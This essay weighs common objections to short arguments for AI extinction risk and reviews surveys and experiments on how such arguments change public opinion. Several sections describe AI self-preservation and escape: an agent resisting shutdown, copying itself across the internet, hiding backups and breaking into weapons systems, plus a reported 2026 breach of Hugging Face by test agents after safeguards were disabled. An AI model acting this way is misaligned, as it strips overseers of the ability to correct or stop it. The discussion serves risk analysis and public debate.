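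The most common objection is that other problems, such as climate change, are more urgent than AI. Someone can think this and still accept every step of the long argument, including that AI might kill everyone. The sentence prompts this objection by listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which many respondents took to mean that the dangers were equally bad. Rethink Priorities points out that these people might still support action on AI. Dropping the comparison might have avoided some of their objections, but the comparison also makes clear that the sentence is about mass death rather than lost jobs.

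Many respondents seemed to think that nobody needs to work on the problem while AI still can't wipe us out. In Field's survey of experts, 42 percent similarly agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. The usual reply is that preparation takes time and AI may improve quickly. *Superintelligence FAQ* makes this point in reply to a researcher who had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. If 100 colonists doubled their numbers every 20 years, they would take about 520 years to reach three-quarters of a limit of 10 billion, but only about 8 more to reach the limit.

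Even a good reason not to wait for obvious trouble doesn't tell us when to act. In a discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one commenter compared waiting to going out for drinks on March 5, 2020, just before the pandemic closed the bars. The reply was that people could have said the same about computers in the 1950s, when a pause would have been a mistake. The 1950s comparison is much less convincing now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

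Writers on AI risk put a lot of effort into rarer objections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, has separate sections on "AI Is Just Software", "AI Has No Body" and the charge that AI risk is science fiction, although only two of Rethink Priorities' 342 respondents mentioned AI's lack of a body.

### "We can switch it off"

Some people object that we could simply turn a dangerous AI off, which denies that it could prevail in a conflict with us. Phrases like "loss of control" and "minds that we cannot steer" can prompt this objection, because most readers have dealt with a misbehaving computer by turning it off. Researchers disagree sharply about it. When Field asked them to rate their agreement from 1 to 5, academics averaged 2.93 and the few safety researchers in the sample averaged 1.29.

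There are two kinds of standard reply. The first is about whether we *could* switch the AI off. An agent that expects a shutdown has reason to prevent it, and one that has copied itself elsewhere will survive the loss of any one machine. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, compares such an AI to a computer virus, which is hard to get rid of once it has spread.

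Other replies question whether we would shut an AI system down, even if we could. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine shutting down Google's web services, which run on millions of servers in dozens of places and earn a great deal of money. Anthony Aguirre expects that we may someday be no more able to turn off our AI systems than we are to turn off social media. But Google could close its search engine, and it stays open because neither the company nor its users want it closed.

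These comparisons shift the question from whether we could shut an AI down to whether we would, which matters just as much, since an off switch doesn't protect anyone if nobody is willing to use it. *Can't we just unplug it?* asks who "we" are and how we would agree to do it. Even a willing company might struggle to act quickly. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an engineer discovering that GPT-4 is about to copy itself across the internet. To stop it, OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT and several services through which other companies use the model, across multiple data centers.

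The replies about ability answer the objection only for an AI that can already outwit the people running it. The objection is mostly right about today's models. OpenAI could apparently have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but its staff decided not to. 80,000 Hours agrees that we should try to keep powerful systems "unpluggable", so people who rely on the off switch have good reason to support rules that keep it working.

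### "It only predicts words"

One of Rethink Priorities' respondents said that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", an objection that the names "language model" and "chatbot" encourage. If AI could never do more than that, companies would not be on their way to building superintelligence, and the models would not pursue goals.

The reply is that a simple task can require great ability. Predicting the last line of a mathematical proof, for example, is easier if you can follow the proof. People who said that word prediction could never achieve a particular thing have often been wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, Yann LeCun claimed in 2022 that models like ChatGPT would never be able to say what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it, but GPT-4 could explain it easily. In 2016, *Superintelligence FAQ* conceded that no AI could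 yet pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

As of late 2026, AI's results in mathematics and software have refuted the objection as a claim about what AI can do. Developers also no longer train models only to predict, since they reward them for getting the right result. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts asking an AI to modify a computer game, which it did on the first try, and concludes that AIs don't just answer queries but "do stuff".

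A better objection is that AI will do all this as a tool. 80,000 Hours attributes this view to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that people will keep controlling AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own. 80,000 Hours replies that companies want to replace workers, not just equip them. In chess and medical diagnosis, AI has sometimes done better alone than with a human, so keeping a person involved may become a handicap.

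This explains why companies would build systems that work unsupervised, but not why those systems would have lasting goals. An accountant's AI could prepare a tax return from start to finish and have no further goals after filing it. 80,000 Hours suggests that an AI that replaced a chief executive would have to pursue profit over months or years, which is closer to the lasting goals the argument depends on. The disagreement is therefore about which jobs people will give AI and how they will train it for them, and recent progress in mathematics doesn't settle that.

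### "Nobody would program it to be evil"

Several of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought that AI would do only what people programmed it to do, and so denied that its goals would differ from ours. Talk of AI "turning on us" can invite this objection because it suggests malice, which readers may assume a programmer would have to put there.

The standard reply to the objection that computers do exactly what we tell them has reversed. *Superintelligence FAQ* accepted that they do and said this was the problem. *Deadly by Default*, a 2024 primer by a MIRI employee, replies that we don't tell modern AI systems what to do at all. Developers test many versions and keep the ones that pass, but a system with the wrong goals can pass too, as Soares noted about helpful chatbots.

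The newer reply is right about today's models and shows that "program" is the wrong word, but it doesn't show that the result will be dangerous. *Deadly by Default* argues that any particular goal is a very small target in a very large space, so we are unlikely to hit the one we want. But training doesn't pick goals at random. 80,000 Hours quotes the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that secret murder plots don't help an AI with the tasks it is trained on, so there is no reason for training to favor them. Even so, Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent. 80,000 Hours compares this to a plane with the same chance of crashing, which it considers far too risky.

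The objection that an AI would have to be evil to harm us is easier to answer. An AI could harm us without hating us, just as people cleared gorillas' forests without hating gorillas. Whether its indifference would be fatal depends on how much the AI would take of what we need.

A more sophisticated critic grants that AI could be disastrous but blames people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

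1. AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failings.
3. We have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first claim because researchers who never meet might each act responsibly and still make discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call their lack of coordination a human failing, but by that standard every technological accident involves one, and the claim becomes trivial. The conclusion doesn't follow either, because we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Some failings may also be impossible to fix, just as house fires need oxygen but people don't prevent them by removing the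 air.

This reply answers the objection, but the critics are right about much of the practical work. Before the breach of Hugging Face, people at OpenAI turned off safeguards and misjudged an alarm, and fixing those failures doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

### "It has no body"

One objection is that an AI would have no means of taking over or killing people, since a program can't pick up a gun. The reply is that it could use the means humans already have. *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum. *Deadly by Default* adds that an AI able to end wars or reverse climate change would have to understand people well enough to influence them.

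Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, got rich without ever appearing in person. This is weaker evidence that an AI could take power from people trying to stop it, since Bitcoin's early users joined willingly. Still, the agents that carried out the Hugging Face breach had no bodies, so AI's lack of a body is no longer much of a reason to expect it to be harmless.

A stronger version, also found in the replies to dynomight's story, is that an AI would depend on human workers for its energy and chips. Blake Richards and others make this argument in an essay. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without our help, for example by making money on the financial markets. That doesn't answer the objection, because the AI could buy chips only while somebody was making them. But an AI could keep the workers alive and still take control from them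 permanently, which would be a catastrophe short of extinction. This objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that everyone dies than against the claim that we lose control.

### "It's science fiction"

The objection that AI catastrophe is science fiction makes sense only as shorthand for another claim, usually that there is no evidence for the warning. Whether a scenario has appeared in fiction has no bearing on whether it will happen. Novelists wrote about trips to the moon before anyone went there, and they have also written about time travel.

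*Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out the investor Marc Andreessen's case against these warnings as a list of premises. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, that the warnings contain no testable predictions, and that they are contradictory because they describe an AI that can destroy the world but is derailed by a bug or a blindly followed rule. The last objection is close to Pinker's complaint that a brilliant machine would know better, and the same reply applies, since an AI could know what people want without wanting it too. The first assumes, without saying so, that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. It is extraordinary in the sense that nothing has wiped out humanity before, but machines that outdo people at everything would also be unprecedented.

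*Superintelligence FAQ* replies to the objection that this "sounds a lot like science fiction" by listing important people who take the idea seriously, including Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. This changes the subject from whether the idea is plausible to whether it is respectable. A better reply is to point to things models have already done, because a critic can check them. These examples support only the early part of the story, though, and the final part, in which machines defeat humanity, still rests on argument.

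Fiction can also make people too relaxed. *Deadly by Default* reports that most of the people asked about AI risk believed that even if the machines won at first, the survivors would band together and beat them, as they do in films.

One objection is that talk of AI doom sounds like dystopian fiction. Carlini reports in *machines of ruthless efficiency* that many reasonable researchers find the resemblance so strong that they also dismiss nearer risks that sound nothing like fiction. If so, warnings about extinction could harm work on present dangers by making it look silly too.

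### "It distracts from present harms"

Critics more often object that talk of extinction takes up attention that should go to biased software, false information and invasions of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Phrases such as "global priority" invite this complaint, because not everything can be a priority.

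The objection that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from other problems is about what we should discuss, not whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, news about it would distract people from road safety, but the asteroid would still be coming. A reply that only argues that the danger is real therefore doesn't answer the objection.

Swoboda and colleagues reply on the critics' own ground. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

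- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the debate about policy and push for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

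They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they grant that there may be some tradeoffs. That seems fair, but their evidence doesn't rule out much. New laws on deepfakes show that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms, but not whether they would have passed more such laws if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Researchers can make that kind of comparison through experiments, at least for the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits), while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines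 in the manner of the *New York Times*.

The table gives the average change in people's ratings after they read the headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
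| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm too. Across all groups in the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

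In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The drop was 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study didn't replicate this result. Its margin of error was roughly 0.3 points in either direction, so a true drop of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with its findings. Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is a better description than their title.

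This survey is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weak evidence about the effects of years of such headlines, and no evidence about the executives and politicians in the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct. Showing that talk of extinction has taken up governments' time or donors' money would require evidence about meetings and budgets, which a survey of readers can't provide.

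### "It's company hype"

None of the categories in Rethink Priorities' analysis is about companies, but critics of the industry often make this charge. Short cases are open to it when they rely on the word of people who sell AI, as the 2023 statement partly does.

The charge of hype can mean that companies exaggerate what their products can do, which would make superintelligence less likely, or that they exaggerate the danger to make their products sound impressive. The reply to the first is to look at how the models perform in independent tests. In reply to the second, Swoboda and colleagues note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the harm they cause. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, mentions powerful lobbies' efforts against AI regulation, which are hard to explain if companies simply want everyone to be afraid.

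An executive may enjoy vague talk about a superintelligence ten years away, though, and still dislike a specific complaint about this year's model. Swoboda and colleagues cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as evidence that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm, but it is just as consistent with OpenAI wanting to decide which harms people discussed.

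The charge matters a great deal for a short case that consists of company leaders' signatures, because the leaders' word is the evidence. It hardly matters for the four-step argument, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote it or who paid for it.

### "We will notice trouble and step in"

One objection is that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn it off. Short cases are open to this objection because they rarely explain why nobody stops the AI in time. Cases built on incidents are especially open to it, since we know about an incident only because somebody noticed. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, raised the objection as a question in 2016. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.

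Swoboda and colleagues call the full version the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. A superintelligence could threaten us only after we had passed several checkpoints, and at each of them people could intervene. They could:

- decide not to build it
- keep control of the resources it needs
- stop short of a fully automated economy
- keep it away from weapons of mass destruction
- shut it down

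The argument concludes only that humans are *able* to prevent the catastrophe. Many people who fear AI would accept this, since they campaign for this kind of intervention. The argument is reassuring only if we also assume that people will use that ability.

Swoboda and colleagues think that only the first checkpoint is promising. They argue that once a superintelligence exists, it could make money, persuade people, break into weapons systems and hide backup copies of itself. Even that checkpoint requires us to recognize a dangerous system before we finish it, and to agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

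The point about cooperation is strong. The dismissal of the later checkpoints doesn't address the objection, because it assumes a machine already far better than we are at nearly everything. Most people who expect us to intervene are thinking of the years before that, when AI systems are capable enough to cause alarm but not to defeat us. What happens in that period is still an open question, as Kraus argues in a Lawfare review.

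*Second Thoughts* describes officials who left a rocket outdoors as a storm developed because moving it would have delayed the launch. They kept persuading themselves that the forecast wasn't so bad, and by the time a hurricane was clearly coming, it was too late to move the rocket. *Deadly by Default* predicts that AI developers will behave the same way, since each improvement earns them more money and there is always a reason to think the dangerous stage is still some way off. It recommends building the brakes before anyone is sure they are needed.

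The events of 2026 don't refute the objection, but they make it less reassuring. People at OpenAI noticed the problem but stepped in too late to prevent the breach of Hugging Face. Defenders of the objection can cite the recovery, and critics can cite the delay, but neither fact shows how the same people would do against a more capable system that was trying to keep them calm.

### How the wording moves the objection

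A writer can often avoid one of these objections by choosing different words, but the new words tend to invite another. Calling AI a "mind" is a quick answer to "it's just a tool", but it starts a dispute about consciousness, and some of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought AI was harmless because it couldn't be conscious or feel emotion. *Deadly by Default* correctly states that its argument doesn't require a conscious machine, but a writer who has used the word "mind" will need a paragraph to explain this. "A system that plans" avoids the dispute but reminds readers of the navigation software in their cars.

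Detail has a similar drawback. People who ask how a program without a body could hurt anyone want a concrete story, so Yudkowsky and Soares tell one in their book. In The Argument's summary, the AI releases a mild-seeming virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, which it knows people will ask it to cure. The story shows how an AI could hurt people, but it sounds much more like science fiction than "AI could be dangerous" does. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they aren't predicting this particular plot, but readers can still find fault with each part of it.

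Replacing "extinction" with "serious harm" should satisfy some of the 23.4 percent who didn't believe in extinction. But serious harm has many causes besides AI, so the softer wording makes it easier to object that other problems matter more.

The table applies this to the main kinds of short case. Rethink Priorities collected objections only to the 2023 statement, so the other rows are judgments based on the wording.

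| Kind of short case | Objections it invites | Objections it mostly avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan: "minds smarter than us that we cannot steer" | We can switch it off; it isn't conscious; corporations are like that too | It's just a tool |
| Numbered steps: the four-step argument | We will notice and step in; AI isn't a threat yet | Nobody would program it to be evil; it's company hype |
| Analogy: the arrival of aliens | It's science fiction; we build AI and can program it | It's just a tool; it has no body |
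| Analogy: the paperclip maximizer | It would know better; nobody would build one | Nobody would program it to be evil |
| Appeal to experts: the 2023 statement | Other problems matter more; it distracts from present harms; it's company hype | Only cranks believe this |
| Incident: the breach of Hugging Face | We will notice and step in; the test caused it | It only predicts words; it has no body; it's science fiction |
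| Official phrase: "loss of control" | We can switch it off | It isn't conscious; it's science fiction |

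## What short arguments do to people's opinions

An argument worded to avoid an objection may still not change anyone's mind. Several researchers have shown people an argument, message or story about AI and then asked what they thought. Most of these tests are small, and they measure different things.

Suppose a woman reads a leaflet about flooding in her town. She may *understand* why the river could flood without thinking it will. She may *believe* a flood is likely but not be *concerned*, because she lives on a hill. Or she may be concerned but never *act*, for example by buying insurance.

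Similarly, people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without considering it a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely to name AI (about 7 percent) than voters in general.

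In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two polls asked different questions. Their results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

### One paragraph at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the most direct test of short cases. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, then estimated the likelihood again. The arguments were brief summaries like those in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, most of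 which have two to four steps.

In the main poll, 65 percent of people didn't change their estimate, 20 percent (roughly 100 people) raised it and 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those 175 people had each tossed a coin to decide which way to move, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about 7 percent of the time. So the poll is only weak evidence that a short argument raises people's estimates of the danger.

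Many of the changes may reflect how people entered their answers rather than changes of mind. People who used a slider changed their answers much more, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. People who had buttons also gave lower estimates before they read anything. Young suggested that buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Someone whose estimate depends on how they enter it probably didn't have a settled estimate to begin with.

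In some of the polls, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. In the published list, for example, one counterargument to the worry that nobody understands how AI systems work is that people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding them. With counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

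Only 40 people saw the counterarguments, and they took part in different polls from the people who didn't, so this comparison is rough. But a gap of 21 to 7 is hard to attribute to chance. The gap matters for short cases because they usually leave out the objections, which readers may then encounter elsewhere. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to find out whether people were reacting to its content or just its presence.

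The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity becoming uncontrollable. In these arguments, AI might give some people the power to create a future that others would hate, speed up the invention of dangerous technologies, or make events move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival with its own goals were less effective, although they are much closer to the best-known short cases.

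The appeal to expert opinion did worst. It cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, while the median participant had started at 11 percent. A reader plausibly suggested that estimates fell because many participants learned that the experts were less worried than they were. If so, the participants were responding sensibly to the evidence. Still, only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking.

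### A dummy argument about music

Grace and Young also included a control passage, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants who got it had been told to expect an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Of the 11 passages, it ranked third for being "compelling" and third from last for raising people's estimates.

All 11 passages had average ratings between 2 and 3. An argument about superintelligence was rated 2.7, but a passage about music got about the same, so the rating is weak evidence that the argument persuaded people. Participants may have been rating the writing or their agreement with individual claims, and some may not have been paying attention. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

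Anyone who says that an argument works has to show that it works better than a passage that gives no reason for its conclusion. Drug trials use placebos for the same reason. If 40 percent of patients recover after taking a drug, we can't credit the drug until we know what percentage recover after taking a placebo.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, a small study without a placebo, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the whole task, and 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned. This figure is hard to compare with the 20 percent who raised their estimates in Grace and Young's main poll, because Wilson asked people whether the text had affected their concern and offered three answers for an increase but only one for a decrease. Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted to help. Without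 a dummy text, we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading about music.

Wilson's text about expert opinion scored second-highest of the four, while the appeal to experts came last in Grace and Young's poll. Neither result is strong. The differences between Wilson's texts weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which kind of argument is best.

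Some evidence supports asking people how persuasive a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combines earlier research, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitude afterward. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that correlations like this can't show which of two messages persuades more.

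| Reader | Rating of message A | Change in estimate after A | Rating of message B | Change in estimate after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 3 | 0 points | 1 | +4 points |
| Average | 4 | +1 point | 2 | +5 points |
| Trusting | 5 | +2 points | 3 | +6 points |

Among readers of the same message, those who rate it more highly also change their estimates more. But every reader prefers message A to message B, even though B persuades them more. A campaign that chose its message by the ratings would therefore pick A, the less persuasive one.

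Something similar may have happened in Field's survey of AI experts. The experts found an excerpt by Stuart Russell the most plausible and convincing of the four readings, but none of the readings clearly changed their beliefs.

### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first on average, those about children also scored highly, and those about existential risk came last.

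This method measures only how the messages compare with each other, so a message that comes last could still be effective. The headlines about extinction that Hoes and Gilardi tested did make people see AI as somewhat more dangerous. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether their messages changed anyone's beliefs or whether anyone signed anything.

Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt that talking about jobs would lead many people to act. Participants cared deeply about losing their jobs, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

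Each theme also had only three messages. One odd message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health, and a weak message could have done the same to existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst across all demographics, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public to demand rules on AI. Before presenting the test, the authors argue at length that talk of extinction puts people off, so they expected the result. They still take extinction seriously. They hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit that this anger might lead only to parental controls on chatbots.

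Soares gives the opposite advice, that people who are worried about extinction should talk about extinction. The test doesn't settle this disagreement, because Soares could reply that a petition about jobs asks for the wrong thing even if more people would sign it.

### Executives' warnings and a true story

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests by the research firm Engagious, one in late July 2026 and one in August. Groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard scripts about AI risk and turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing.

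The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August script, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and warnings about the future that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

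The story reminded people of *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. These comparisons apparently didn't hurt the argument, though they could have invited the objection that AI catastrophe is science fiction. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have encouraged people to mention films and made the objection less damaging.

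It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the story, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI dehumanizes them. Engagious doesn't report the size of each group, and focus groups are usually small. Participants also heard about jobs, data centers and harm to children before they heard about the breach, so nobody tested the story on its own. The scripts were advocacy meant to build support for regulation.

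A YouGov poll fits the July result. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings from executives and scientists. But many other things happened then too, including a change of president, so the poll can't show that the warnings persuaded liberals.

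Participants in July supported all six policies Engagious described, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The story of the breach may therefore have changed what people believed without being necessary for their support. Quinnipiac similarly found that more Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies (86 percent) than are concerned about human survival (73 percent).

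### An hour at Harvard

Longer arguments might change opinions more than a paragraph or a script does. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

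Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Sixty-one percent chose the same range both times.

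| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their opinions most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. The result for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates. People also described their earlier knowledge only after the event, when those who had just learned a lot may have realized how little they knew before.

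The audience was not representative of the general public. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The researchers also told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes high estimates more reasonable. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not survey the audience again a month later.

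Still, the audience at the event heard counterarguments, as respondents to Grace and Young's polls did, but the audience's estimates went up while the respondents' went down. Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, whereas the polls left them unanswered. That could explain the difference, but so could the choice of audience.

### Eight weeks of debate

Participants in the longest test changed their opinions the least. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full account of this test, the Forecasting Research Institute's exchange between 11 skeptics about AI catastrophe and 11 people concerned about it. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls with members of the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

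The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even the small rise among skeptics is doubtful, because their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

The debate didn't necessarily cause the fall in the concerned group's estimates either. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

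Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that people can understand an argument thoroughly and still not believe its conclusion. It also counts against Field's suggestion that skepticism comes mostly from unfamiliarity with the research, at least for people like these. But the institute had picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters who had already considered the question in an earlier tournament, so people with less settled opinions might change their minds more.

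Here too, many skeptics thought the risk was low but still found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent may want much the same precautions as someone who puts it at 25 percent.

The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their estimates if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. Three years later, the conservatives Engagious studied reacted similarly: a true story persuaded them after the word of three executives had not. The two groups are very different, so their agreement is encouraging for short cases built on incidents. But Engagious reports only that the conservatives found a catastrophe plausible, which is a much smaller step than finding it likely.

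### The effect of length

None of these studies shows whether a short argument persuades people more or less than a longer version of the same argument. The nearest attempt comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks. In April 2023 it showed 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos, with 50 people seeing each. Before and after, participants listed three things that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The group counted people as more aware if they mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list, which roughly 30 to 52 percent did, depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 points.

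Combining these results with those from an earlier round, the group found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more. But the articles also had different authors, appeared in different publications and made different arguments. Yudkowsky's article in Time magazine produced the largest rise in the average estimate, which could be due to its length, its bluntness or the magazine's reputation. Articles from outlets that people trusted more also tended to have larger effects. And someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction is likely to think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction, whether or not the article convinced them.

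Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, controlled the content much more carefully, but they varied the wording instead of the length. They gave 718 people neutral articles about AI. One version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and another said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. The articles weren't arguments for catastrophe, but if the result holds for short versions of that case too, calling an AI a "mind" may matter less than writers suppose.

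Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if their opinion of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't. But the results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts convinced people that humans might lose control of AI, which is the claim that matters most to the case for catastrophe.

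It is tempting to line up the studies by length and look for a pattern, but they differ in almost every other way.

| Study | What people read or heard | What researchers measured | Control group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | Belief | Yes, read nothing |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Belief; how compelling it seemed | Yes, read about music |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Single messages, side by side | Which message seemed most likely to prompt action | No |
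| Wilson | A text of a few minutes | Concern and support for regulation, as people described the change themselves | No |
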